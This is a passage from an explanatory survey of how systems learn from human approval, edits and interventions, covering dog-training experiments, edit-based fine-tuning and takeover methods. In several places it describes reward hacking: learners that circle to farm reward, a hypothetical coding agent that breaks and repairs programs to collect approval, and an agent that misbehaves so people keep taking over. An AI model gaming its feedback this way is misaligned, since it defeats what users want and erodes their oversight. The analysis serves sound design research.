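An exact round also requires that the model can represent any mixture of drafts. Suppose an assistant proposes meeting times by choosing the day and the hour independently. It picks Thursday over Friday 60% of the time and three o'clock over four o'clock 60% of the time. The user approves only "Thursday at three" and "Friday at four", so 52% of proposals succeed. An exact round would produce only those two proposals, 69% and 31% of the time, but the assistant can't do this while it chooses the day and the hour independently.

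This model can't do that. With imitation, it can do no better than choosing Thursday 69% of the time and three o'clock 69% of the time, which raises its approval rate only to 57%. Reinforcement learning with the logarithmic reward and a KL weight of 1 would make it propose Thursday at three every time, because any mixture includes proposals that the user always rejects. Reinforcement learning gives up some approved options to avoid the rejected ones, while imitation spreads probability over everything the user approved. Further rounds of imitation close the gap here, raising the approval rate to 72% after two rounds and 93% after three.

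*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compares fitting a policy directly to preference pairs with first training a reward model on the pairs and then using it to grade the policy's new outputs. The paper proves that both methods give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions and training is perfect. In practice, the results differed when a 1.4-billion-parameter model learned to summarise posts. An AI judge preferred its summaries to human-written ones 49.7% of the time after direct training and 56.1% after training with the reward model. Both versions used the same human data, loss function and number of steps.

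The reward model learned from the same pairs, so it can't have added information about what people prefer. The explanation that held up best in the paper's tests is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a model can learn to judge from fewer examples. If so, the gap should shrink when writing becomes easy, and it nearly vanished for two-word summaries (21.9% against 23.2%). The same reasoning may apply to someone with a fixed set of approvals, who could train a model to predict them and use it to grade new drafts, but the experiments used only pairs.

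### Tasks of many steps

Both derivations still hold if a "draft" is a long text, because the model controls every word. When an assistant acts, sees what happens and acts again, the policy gradient for a reward of 1 at the end of an approved run still equals the gradient for imitating every step in the approved runs. But the logarithmic equivalence no longer holds, because filtering also favors runs in which the assistant got lucky.

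Suppose a first step X leads half the time to a situation where the user approves the outcome 90% of the time, and half the time to one where the user approves 10% of the time. Step Y always leads to a situation with a 45% chance of approval. Filtered imitation makes X more likely, because X's average chance of approval is 50% and Y's is 45%. If the reward is the logarithm of the chance of approval in the situation reached, reinforcement learning averages log 0.9 and log 0.1 for X. This gives X the same score as a certain 30% chance, so Y becomes more likely. A designer who wants as many approvals as possible should prefer X, so filtered imitation serves that goal better here than the reinforcement learning method that is supposed to be equivalent.

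Long runs also make it harder to tell which step led to the approval. Imitating a whole approved run copies its wasted steps, and penalising a whole rejected run also discourages its good ones. The failed solutions in *Unearthing Gems from Stones* were useful for training partly because they often included checks on earlier reasoning and attempts at other approaches. Reinforcement learning can separate good steps from bad ones only if it estimates the advantage of each. Lambert explains that PPO, a widely used algorithm, trains a second model to make these estimates, while simpler methods give every word in an answer the same score. Pairs of people won all their games in Chen and colleagues' study, but even the best model lost some. Chen and colleagues suspect that it lost them because training assigned credit poorly to earlier turns.

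If the user judges each step separately, whether the methods agree depends on the discount factor. Suppose an approval gives a reward of 1 and a rejection gives 0. The user approves step X but rejects the two steps after it, and rejects step Y but approves the two steps after it. With a discount factor of 0, X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0, so the reward learner prefers X, which is also the step that filtered imitation keeps. With a discount factor of 0.9, X is still worth 1 but Y is worth 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so the reward learner prefers Y even though the user rejected it.

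## What people mean when they reward and punish a learner

What the user means by approval determines whether a learner should ever choose a step the user rejects in order to get more approval later. The user may intend approval as a reward for the learner to add up, and choose the amounts with that in mind, or may use it only to mark each step as right or wrong. Researchers have tested which way people use approval, mostly by asking them to train animated dogs.

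The two intentions look the same when the learner makes only one choice. A user who wants a particular email reply will reward it under either intention. They differ only when the learner takes several steps and can return to where it started.

### A dog that never goes home

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) used a three-by-three grid of tiles, with a dog starting at the bottom left and a house at the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, so the correct route is up, up, right, right. The other four tiles are garden, which the dog should avoid.

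Suppose the owner gives +1 for every correct move and −1 for every wrong one. After going up, up and right, the dog has earned 3 points and stands next to the house. If it goes in, it earns one more point and the day ends. But it can also move down into the garden (−1), go down again (−1), and step left onto the starting tile (+1, because leaving the garden is correct). These six moves earn 2 points, and the dog can repeat them. Going straight home earns 4 points, going home after one lap earns 6, and going home after two laps earns 8.

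This loop is a positive reward cycle, which Ho and colleagues define as a loop that departs from the intended behaviour and is worth more to the learner, after discounting, than that behaviour. They prove that a fixed pattern of feedback containing such a loop can't teach the intended behaviour to a reward maximiser. With a discount factor of 0.9, circling forever is worth 4.09 and walking home 3.44, so the dog keeps circling. With a discount factor of 0.5, circling is worth 1.62 and walking home 1.88, so it goes home. A myopic dog also goes home, because next to the house it compares only the immediate rewards, +1 for going in and −1 for turning into the garden.

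A dog that takes feedback as a signal has no reason to circle in and out of the garden, however much it cares about the future. It has learned that turning into the garden is wrong, and the praise it gets for leaving doesn't change that. Ho and colleagues model such a learner as using Bayes' rule to infer the policy the teacher has in mind.

An owner who knew the dog was maximising reward could easily remove the loop by rewarding the dog only for entering the house, or by keeping each reward below half the size of each punishment. If people leave such loops in place, they probably don't expect the dog to add up their feedback.

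### Judging one move at a time

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) first reported the basic experiment, and the 2019 paper analysed the same data further. Thirty-nine people recruited online watched 24 single moves, covering every possible move in the garden. A differently coloured dog made each one, so that people would judge each move on its own. People responded with a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

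The researchers then added up each person's responses to the six moves of the loop. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people.

These sums assume that the slider's values match how a dog weighs scoldings and treats, so the researchers also asked people what dogs prefer. Thirty-five of the 39 said a dog would rather have two scoldings and four praises than nothing at all. The 2019 paper checked five loops, partly against each person's own answers to such questions. By this measure, too, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would gain from repeating.

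People might treat a biscuit as an incentive and "good dog" as a message. To check this, Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 more people. Half could give only physical feedback (a shock, a tap, a rub or a biscuit) and half only verbal feedback. The results were nearly identical. In the physical version, 36 of 40 people created a loop that gave the learner a net reward, as did 35 of 40 in the verbal version.

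These results count strongly against the idea that people set incentives, but they don't all support the idea that people signal correctness. The researchers grouped the original 39 people by their feedback. Fifteen rewarded right moves and punished wrong ones, as the signalling account predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step along the path, even a step away from the house. The remaining eight followed other patterns.

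Neither account predicts this permissive group. A reward maximiser could exploit their feedback by pacing back and forth on the path. A learner that takes feedback as a signal would conclude that both directions are right, so it would learn to stay on the path but not to go home. Eleven of the 16 had mentioned the house when describing the goal, so most of them understood the task. They may have planned to teach the dog in stages, starting with staying on the path.

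These teachers seem to have used a reward to mean that a move was allowed, much as a user may send an email that is merely acceptable. A designer who assumed that every reward marked the best move would misread 41% of the people in the experiment.

### Teaching one dog for several days

In that experiment, people had no chance to reduce their rewards as a dog improved. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 37 people to teach a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog's moves followed a script, though the teachers didn't know this. The dog improved over the first five days, behaved perfectly on the sixth and seventh, and walked the loop on the eighth. The teachers still gave the loop +0.67 on average, and the 2015 paper reports that 24 of the 37 gave it a positive total.

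In a longer version with 41 new people, the dog behaved perfectly for seven days before walking the loop. The loop's average value fell to +0.19, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. People still rewarded correct steps along the path, but less than before.

This is the best evidence in these studies against a simple signalling account, because a right move is equally right on the second day and the eleventh. Teachers may have been gradually withdrawing an incentive, or judging the dog's performance against their expectations, which is the assumption behind COACH. They could follow its progress, since in the eight-day version their ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. Ho and colleagues point out that teachers who wanted to remove the loop could have made it a net loss for the dog, and on average they didn't.

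### Teaching dogs that really learn

A scripted dog never exploits a loop, so its teacher may never notice one. Three further studies, each with 180 people, used learners that changed their behaviour in response to feedback. Each person taught one learner for ten simulated days, and each day ended after ten moves or when the learner reached the house. Four of the six types of learner maximised reward, and two treated feedback as a signal. In one study the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

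The researchers first ran simulated teachers to check that every learner could succeed in the time available. One simulated teacher gave a large reward for arriving and punished steps into the garden or back along the path, and it taught all six types of learner. Another rewarded each correct move and succeeded mainly with the learners that treated feedback as a signal.

The human teachers got results similar to the second simulated teacher's. People taught the whole task to the learners that took feedback as a signal. The reward maximisers learned to stay on the path but did not reliably learn to finish. During the last four days of the study without random exploration, they were about 27 times as likely to be on the path as off it, but they often kept collecting rewards there instead of going in.

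Teachers didn't cut the rewards that learners were exploiting. In the first study, they gave slightly larger rewards for correct moves to learners that planned ahead than to those that learned by trial and error. The planners were better at finding loops that earned a net reward, and in all three studies people had less success teaching them.

These results don't prove that people intend their feedback as a signal. They could be trying to set incentives and doing it badly. As Ho and colleagues acknowledge, even people who understand reinforcement learning often create such loops by accident. Better instructions might help if the problem is a lack of skill, but if people naturally use feedback as a signal, the designer should change the learner. In either case, a system that adds up their feedback will often learn something they didn't want.

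### The bias towards praise

Positive reward cycles are more likely if people praise more than they punish. Of the 46 people Knox and Stone studied, who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or drive the Mountain Car, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts of each. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more praise than punishment.

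This bias is a serious problem when a task ends at a goal. Suppose a learner with a discount factor of 0.99 finds a loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step. Repeating the loop forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. One press of the reward key is worth 1, so a trainer would struggle to make reaching the goal worth more than the loop.

Knox and Stone first tested this on reward models built from the feedback of the 19 Mountain Car trainers. They used each model to train new agents with different discount factors. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance with a discount factor of 1, and 18 did with 0.99. As the discount factor rose, the agents collected more predicted reward and did worse at the task. But these trainers had been teaching a myopic learner and might have given different feedback to a far-sighted one.

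In a second experiment, therefore, each person trained a learner that used the discount factor being tested. A simulated robot had to find water in a maze of 30 squares, and the shortest route took 19 moves. Training stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. There were 42 trainers, seven to ten for each of five discount factors (0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1).

Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. The difference between 0 and 1 was highly significant (p = 0.0006), but the one between 0 and 0.7 could have been chance. After training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with a positive total reward. In their earlier conference paper on the same trainers, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone suggest that "human reward" may be the wrong name for this kind of feedback.

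All the trainers of myopic robots gave mostly positive reward, but most trainers of robots with a discount factor of 0.99 or 1 gave mostly negative reward. This seems to conflict with Ho and colleagues' claim that teachers didn't adapt. One trainer of a robot with a discount factor of 0.9 reported that only the punishment key worked, so at least some people may have adapted deliberately. But a robot that wanders in circles makes more wrong moves, so a trainer who only marks moves as right or wrong will punish it more without changing strategy. Ho and colleagues tested adaptation better by comparing the reward people gave for the same correct moves.

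### Removing the finish line

A myopic learner avoids the problem but depends on the trainer to judge every step. Knox and Stone also solved it by making the task continuous. When the robot reached the water, it went back to the start, so reaching the goal no longer stopped it from earning reward.

The dog example shows why this works. In the original task, going home earns 4 points and then nothing, while the loop keeps earning points forever. If the dog returns to the start each time it enters the house, going home earns 4 points every four moves, or 1 per move. The loop earns 2 points every six moves, or 0.33 per move, so even a far-sighted dog prefers to go home.

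As with Cursor's rewards, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends. In a task that can end, the extra reward encourages the learner to put off finishing. Making the task endless therefore removes the harm done by generous praise, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of permissive teachers. If every step along the path earns the same reward in both directions, the learner gets as much from pacing back and forth as from going home, unless entering the house earns more.

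Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment as a continuous task, with 107 trainers. Robots with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 now did about equally well. The robots at 0.99 had the highest rate of full success, but their lead could have been due to chance.

It seems that some of the far-sighted robots had also learned where the goal was, while most of the other robots had learned only which moves to make. The researchers took the robots that had reached the water five times in training and started them from each of ten squares off the best route. Of the 19 with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten squares. The researchers then blocked the best route near its end. Nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 robots with a discount factor of 0.9 and none with lower values.

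This supports treating approval as reward, because a learner that knows the goal might find a better route than its trainer had in mind. But the result depended on a maze small enough for the robot to recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per move. When Knox and Stone used a method better suited to large problems, which mostly updates squares near the robot, the average time to reach the water for the first time rose from 93 steps to 272. They again attributed this to the bias towards praise. Squares the robot had visited had gained value because trainers had praised it there, while unexplored squares still had a value of zero, so the robot stayed near the squares it had visited. Knox and Stone therefore recommended myopic learning for practical use at the time, and far-sighted learning as a subject for research.

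### Which learner is easiest to teach?

A later experiment suggests that the signalling account is incomplete. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, recruited 791 people online to train dogs on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. The dog started next to the door, and people had to teach it to walk towards the door from every tile. To do this, they first had to teach it to walk away from the door so that it visited the other tiles, and then reverse that lesson.

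Each person trained up to three dogs, for at most 40 steps per dog. The ranges in the table cover two versions of the display. In one version, people could see how their feedback would change the dog's preferences before they gave it.

| Type of learner | Dogs taught successfully |
|---|---|
| Reward maximiser, discount factor 0 | 47–51% |
| Reward maximiser, discount factor 0.1 | 47% |
| Reward maximiser, discount factor 0.45 | 35–37% |
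| Reward maximiser, discount factor 0.9 | 22–25% |
| Signal learner that adds up feedback on each action | 30–33% |
| Signal learner that averages feedback on each action | 26–27% |

Among the reward maximisers, success fell as the discount factor rose, which agrees with Knox and Stone. These learners differed only in their discount factor, and Chuang and colleagues prove that a perfect teacher who knew how each one learned could teach them all equally fast. The differences in success must therefore come from the way people teach.

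The signal learners' poor results are more surprising, because these learners also ignore future reward. The signal learner that averages feedback is mathematically a myopic reward maximiser that gives old and new feedback equal weight. The most successful learner instead gave 90% of the weight to the latest response.

How a learner weighs old feedback against new matters when a teacher reverses a lesson. Suppose the teacher punishes a move four times (−1 each) and then rewards it once (+1). A learner that adds up feedback gives the move a score of −3, and one that averages it gives −0.6. Only the learner that favours recent feedback gives it a positive score, +0.8. The task required such reversals, which may exaggerate the advantage of favouring recent feedback. Still, the result suggests that people want a learner to act on their latest feedback, and that a record of old feedback can interfere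 with this.

Showing people the effect of their feedback in advance helped them finish slightly faster but didn't significantly raise their success rate. This is weak evidence that the mismatch isn't caused only by a lack of information about the learner. The researchers also excluded the 9% of dogs that learned faster than the perfect teacher's average of 11 steps, reasoning that these successes were probably luck. Excluding them may have affected some types of learner more than others.

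### From pretend dogs to software

These experiments took place in worlds of 4, 9 and 30 squares, with people recruited online and learners that were obviously not real. The teachers had no other task, and giving feedback took little effort, whereas a programmer who accepts a code change usually just wants to get on with the project. Ho and colleagues didn't test how people teach a learner presented as an AI system. Knox and Stone's learner was a simulated robot, but its trainers could only press two keys. Someone using a language model can also explain what is wrong.

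A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tested the same question with users of language models or AI agents. So it is only a reasonable guess that these users also approve steps without expecting the system to add up their approvals.

The guess matters little for a system that proposes one email at a time, because it can't repeat a cycle of steps to collect more approval. It matters more for a coding agent that works through many steps. If users give +1 for each bug it fixes and −0.5 for each bug it introduces, an agent trained to maximise its total feedback over many steps can gain 0.5 each time it breaks the program and repairs it. A designer could check existing records for this problem by finding sequences of steps that return the files to an earlier state and adding up the feedback in each. If many of these sequences have a positive total, the designer shouldn't train the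 agent to maximise the sum of its feedback.

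## How to learn from edits, corrections and interventions

An edit shows what the user wanted in place of the draft, but the designer must decide how to use it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses three ways to train a language model on the same edit. The model can learn to copy the edited text, to prefer it to the original, or to reduce the amount of editing needed.

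### Three readings of one edited email

Suppose that when the assistant drafts a reply to the client, it writes "You will have it by Thursday." 50% of the time, the same sentence with "Friday" 40% of the time and a long apology 10% of the time. This time it drafts the Thursday reply, and the user changes the day to Friday and sends it.

An imitation learner raises log π for the Friday reply. If each reply has its own adjustable score, the first training step raises the Friday reply's score by 0.6 and lowers the Thursday reply's by 0.5 and the apology's by 0.1. The apology's score falls even though the user never saw the apology, because imitation treats the edited text as the only correct answer.

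A preference learner turns the edit into a preference pair, with Friday marked as better than Thursday. DPO, the method for preference pairs mentioned earlier, maximises

log σ(β log [π(Friday)/π_start(Friday)] − β log [π(Thursday)/π_start(Thursday)]).

With β = 0.1, the first step raises the Friday reply's score by 0.05, lowers the Thursday reply's by 0.05, and leaves the apology's unchanged.

Under the cost reading, the designer counts the words that the user changed, added or deleted and divides by the length of the draft. In the Thursday draft, the user changed one word in seven if the full stop counts as a word, so the cost is about 0.14. The designer can't tell from this number which reply would have been right. Many logged costs are needed to train a model that predicts the cost of any draft. The designer then trains the policy to minimise the predicted cost plus a KL penalty.

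Suppose the learned cost model assigns a cost of 0 to the Friday reply and 1 to the apology. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the best policy makes each reply's probability proportional to π_start × exp(−cost/0.1). It chooses Friday 77% of the time, Thursday 23%, and the apology almost never. Nearly a quarter of the drafts still give the wrong day because fixing it takes only one word. Edit distance measures how much the user had to type, but a client may mind a wrong date far more than a long apology.

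The readings also differ when the edited text is still imperfect. If the user wanted to add a greeting but was in a hurry, an imitation learner still copies the curt Friday reply. A preference learner only ranks that reply above the Thursday one, so a better reply could still rank higher. When the user sends a draft unedited, the imitation learner gets another example to copy and the cost is zero, but the preference learner gets no information because both halves of the pair are identical.

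### When each reading should win

To compare the three methods, Misra and colleagues make an assumption about users that they call the balance equation. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the chance that a user with request x changes draft y into y′. Then

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x),

where π* is the ideal policy, the one with the lowest expected edit cost plus KL penalty. Suppose that only the Thursday and Friday replies exist, and that the ideal policy writes Friday 80% of the time. The user must then change Thursday to Friday four times as often as the reverse. A further assumption is that the user has at least some chance, g, of producing the best reply whatever the draft was.

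The table compares a thorough editor with one who fixes little at a time. Both satisfy the balance equation, and the assistant initially writes Friday 40% of the time.

| | Thorough editor | Light editor |
|---|---|---|
| Changes Thursday to Friday | 60% | 12% |
| Changes Friday to Thursday | 15% | 3% |
| Share of Friday replies after editing | 70% | 46% |
| Edits towards Friday for each edit towards Thursday | 6 | 6 |

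An imitation learner ends up writing Friday 46% of the time if it trains on the light editor's emails and 70% if it trains on the other's, however many emails it gets. Both editors give a preference learner the same six-to-one ratio, and with β = 1 DPO reaches the ideal 80% in either case. The only difference is that the light editor supplies pairs more slowly, in 8% of emails instead of 42%.

The three theorems generalise this example. Each gives a number of edits, n, that is enough to bring the policy within a tolerated error ε of the ideal policy with probability 1 − δ. |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from.

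For imitation, in slightly simplified form, n must be of the order of log(|Π|/δ)/ε², and the remaining gap is

ε + O((1 − g) × D),

where D is the distance between the starting policy and the ideal one. More data shrinks ε but not the other term. Imitation therefore works well if users' edits usually reach the best reply, or if the starting policy is already close to ideal.

For preference learning, the gap can shrink to ε, but n must be of the order of

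C × log(|Π|/δ) / (β² × σ′(−V)² × ε²).

C is small when the logged drafts and edits resemble what a new policy might write. V limits how far the policy can move from its starting point, and σ′ is the slope of σ. Raising V from 1 to 5 multiplies the required number of edits by about 875. The formula doesn't include editors' habits, so preference learning suits light editors as long as the logs cover the relevant replies.

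For the cost method, n must be of the order of

[log(|Π|/δ) + K × d × log(|F|/δ)] / ε².

Here |F| is the number of candidate cost models and d measures their complexity. K is the average of (π*/π_start)² over the starting policy's drafts. In the example K is 1.7, but if the assistant had started with Friday at 1%, K would be 64. This method works best of the three when the other two do badly, the starting policy sometimes writes good replies, and the cost is easy to predict. Its theorem also doesn't require the balance equation.

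All three formulas give upper limits, so the method with the lowest limit may not do best in practice. The balance equation is also hard to believe for factual edits. The ideal policy gives the Thursday reply some probability whenever the starting policy does, so the equation implies that users sometimes change a correct "Friday" to a wrong "Thursday". The equation is more plausible for matters of taste, such as tone. Misra and colleagues construct an example that satisfies it, but leave a study of human editors to future work.

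### Tests with simulated editors

One study tested imitation and preference learning on two writing tasks adapted from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote summaries or emails, and a larger language model, Qwen 3, simulated the user. Qwen 3 edited each draft to fit hidden preferences that depended on the type of document, such as bullet points for one type and a question-and-answer format for another. A thorough version of this user enforced all the preferences for that type, and a light version enforced a random selection.

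The training logs contained 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails for each kind of editor. In the final test, every policy wrote 200 drafts for a thorough editor, regardless of which kind of editor had supplied its training data. The table gives the mean edit cost per word of the draft, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, light | Emails, thorough | Emails, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
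| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference learning (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among trained policies | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results for summaries match the theory. Imitation cut the cost sharply after training on thorough editors but hardly at all after training on light ones. Preference learning did better than imitation with light editors, but its lead of 0.10 was smaller than imitation's variation between runs (0.19), and the lead disappeared when another language model played the test user (0.78 against 0.77 for imitation). On emails, preference learning beat imitation with both kinds of editor, so how thoroughly people edit can't be the only factor.

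Preference learning on thorough editors' summaries did worse than no training. One possible reason is that the DPO objective depends only on the ratio between the two replies' probabilities. If both replies become a hundred times less likely, the objective doesn't change, and the lost probability can go to text that nobody wrote or approved. DPO policies did tend to repeat the same text until they reached the length limit, and the researchers trimmed such repetition from every method's output.

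Adding the imitation objective trains the model to keep the edited text likely. On summaries, the combined objective produced text that needed much less editing than either objective alone, although the text tended to be repetitive. On emails for users who edit lightly, it did no better than the untrained model.

The other combined method trains three policies, one by imitation, one by DPO and one by both together, and chooses among them during use. Before each draft, it picks the policy with the lowest average edit cost so far, after subtracting a bonus that is larger for policies it has tried less. It can't consistently beat the best of the three because it uses the others for some drafts, but it adapts to the user. Its largest shortfall from the best method across the four settings averaged 0.16, the same as for the combined objective, compared with 0.58 for imitation and 0.87 for preference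 learning.

Misra and colleagues analysed the cost-based method but did not run it, because it is hard to implement. Their version needs the highest cost that any plausible cost model predicts for each draft. The experiments therefore support using edit cost to choose between finished policies, but don't show whether it can be used to train one.

### Learning from slight improvements

The idea that an edit need only improve the draft is older than today's language models. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, studied systems whose users return something slightly better than what they received. In coactive learning, a draft y has a utility U(y) to the user, y* is the best possible draft and ȳ is the user's improved version. Feedback is "α-informative" if

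U(ȳ) − U(y) ≥ α × (U(y*) − U(y)) − ξ.

If the draft is worth 4, the best reply 10 and the edited version 5.5, the user has closed a quarter of the gap, so α can be 0.25. The slack ξ covers edits that close less of the gap or make the draft worse.

Their algorithm, the preference perceptron, describes each draft by a list of features φ and scores it by a weighted sum w · φ. It shows the draft with the highest score, then updates the weights:

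w ← w + φ(ȳ) − φ(y).

Suppose the features are whether the email gives the correct day and whether it has a greeting. The first draft has neither, so its features are (0, 0). The user fixes only the day, giving (1, 0), and the weights become (1, 0). The next draft has the correct day but may still lack a greeting. If the user adds one, the weights become (1, 1), and the assistant prefers emails with both. The user made two small corrections without having to write the ideal email from scratch.

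Shivaswamy and Joachims prove a limit on the average regret, which is how far the drafts fall short of the best ones over T rounds:

average regret ≤ (1/αT) × Σξ + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T).

R is the maximum length of a feature list and w* contains the user's true weights. The algorithm always shows the draft that scores highest under its current weights, so the user's version never scores higher under those weights. This keeps the length of w after T rounds to at most 2R√T. Each update adds the difference between the edited version and the draft to w, so w* · w equals the total improvement the user has made. The dot product of two lists of numbers can't exceed the product of their lengths, so the total improvement is at most 2R√T × ‖w*‖. Since the user closes at least a fraction α of each gap, apart from the slack, dividing by αT gives the result.

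If users close half as much of each gap, the limit on regret doubles, and it takes four times as many rounds to bring it back down. No algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. The algorithm doesn't need to know α. If it updates only every k rounds, the second term grows by a factor of √k. But the limit is uninformative when users send every flawed draft unchanged, because the slack term then equals the regret itself.

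The researchers also checked whether ordinary behaviour provides real improvements. They used records of 16 students who had answered questions with Google, and moved the results each student clicked to the top of the list. The new order was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%, according to human judges' ratings. The feedback was still accurate when the experimenters had reversed the order of the original results.

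The idea later spread to robotics. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) adapts the perceptron to robot arms, so a person can slightly improve a proposed movement instead of demonstrating the best one. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) shows that coactive learning fits into a more general method for learning from corrections, with the same worst-case regret. But the guarantee depends on the user's taste being a weighted sum of features the designer supplied, which is a strong assumption for prose.

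### Describing the preference in words

A language model can supply the features itself by describing what the user seems to want. Gao and colleagues call their framework for this PRELUDE, and it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Their algorithm, CIPHER, works as follows:

1. When a request arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar past requests and the preference it recorded for each.
2. A language model merges these into one description, such as "bullet points, brief", and writes a draft to fit it.
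3. If the user edits the draft substantially, the language model writes a new description that explains the edit. Otherwise CIPHER keeps the description it used.
4. CIPHER stores the description for future requests.

Users can read and correct the description, which they can't do with the parameters of a trained policy. The method also avoids training a separate model for every user.

In tests with GPT-4 as the simulated user, CIPHER's best versions reduced total editing over 200 rounds from 48,269 to 32,974 word pieces for summaries and from 31,103 to 8,391 for emails. With an assistant that knew the true preferences, the totals were 6,573 and 1,851. The inferred description of the user's preferences had to match the type of request. When the researchers inferred one description for all summaries, the simulated user edited more than with an assistant that learned nothing.

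There is little evidence from people. In 73% of 15 comparisons, a majority of seven evaluators preferred CIPHER's summary to the strongest competing method's. When three people edited summaries, they left 60% of CIPHER's unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preferences. But the researchers had told these editors which preferences to enforce, so the test didn't show whether CIPHER can learn a person's own preferences.

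PRELUDE also assumes that a hidden preference drives every edit. Changing the deadline from Thursday to Friday corrects a fact, but a model that must explain the edit as a preference might record "prefers later deadlines". A designer would need to separate corrections of fact from corrections of style before storing either.

### When a supervisor takes over

People can also correct a system while it acts, as when a safety driver grabs the wheel or a programmer stops a coding agent and types the next command. A takeover resembles an edit, but its timing is informative too.

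The simplest approach treats a takeover as a demonstration. In HG-DAgger, a person watches a robot and takes over when they see fit, and the robot learns to copy the person's actions. This fixes a weakness of learning from complete demonstrations, which rarely show how to recover from the learner's own mistakes. In the worst case, errors grow with the square of the task's length under ordinary imitation, but only in proportion to the length under interactive correction.

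However, an intervention may be a poor example to imitate. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of learning to avoid the situation.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, address this by also learning from the periods when the person does nothing. They assume that a watching expert who leaves the robot alone finds its actions "good enough", even if the expert would have acted differently. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), learns a cost Q for each action in each situation, and sorts the data into three groups:

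- Actions well before a takeover should have a cost below a threshold B.
- Actions just before a takeover should have a cost above B.
- During a takeover, the expert's action should cost less than any alternative.

The penalty for a good-enough action is max(0, Q − B), which is zero when the cost Q is below the threshold B. This avoids the problem, described earlier, of copying passable emails along with excellent ones, because the threshold marks a reply only as acceptable and doesn't limit how much better another reply can score.

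In a test with a small robot car on a sharp right turn, HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions from 223 steps of human control and EIL from 311. But the HG-DAgger car weaved jerkily, because its examples were mostly sudden recoveries. On the researchers' measure of jerkiness, HG-DAgger scored 0.0217, EIL 0.0135 and the human driver 0.0114. Spencer and colleagues also prove that a policy can copy recoveries almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them. In their simulations, experts wasted effort when they took over too readily, but the car learned nothing if they almost never took over.

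Luo and colleagues drop the assumption that the person acts well during a takeover. Their method, RLIF, gives a reward of −1 to the action just before a takeover and 0 to every other action, then uses reinforcement learning to avoid takeovers. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action two steps before the penalised one still receives a discounted penalty of −0.81, so the car can learn to slow down early.

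| Reading | Untouched actions | Action just before the takeover | Person's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration (HG-DAgger) | Ignored | Ignored | Copied |
| "Good enough" (EIL) | Cost below threshold | Cost above threshold | Copied |
| Negative reward (RLIF) | Reward 0 | Reward −1 | Used as experience, not as a model |

RLIF relies on people being better judges than performers. In theory, its shortfall from the best policy is at most

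min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ).

V* is the value of the best policy, V_exp that of the expert's own actions and V_ref that of the standard by which the expert judges the robot. The last term grows with the size of mistake the expert tolerates (δ) and with how often the robot departs from the expert's choices (ε). For imitation, the first part of the limit is V* − V_exp. If the best policy is worth 100, the expert's own actions 40 and the expert's standard 90, the first part is 10 for RLIF and 60 for imitation.

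Luo and colleagues tested this on simulated robots with simulated experts of varying skill. A score of 100 matches a strong reference policy.

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Turning a pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
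| Hopping | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

RLIF far outperformed weak experts and usually did much worse with random takeovers, so the timing clearly carried information. But the comparison with HG-DAgger favoured RLIF. RLIF's simulated experts stepped in based on a separate, often much better, estimate of how well the robot was doing, while HG-DAgger's stepped in when the robot's action differed enough from their own. RLIF's performance also fell when the researchers made the separate estimate less accurate. With a human operator, a real robot arm learned to insert a tightly fitting peg with 100% success in 20 minutes, which shows that a person's timing can be good enough.

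### Rewarding the correction without rewarding the mistake

Rewarding the person's actions during a takeover, instead of penalising what came before, can teach an agent to provoke takeovers. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, gave each of those actions a reward of +1, and the agent learned to misbehave constantly so that people would keep taking over. With a discount factor of 0.9, a permanent takeover is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while driving well without help earns nothing.

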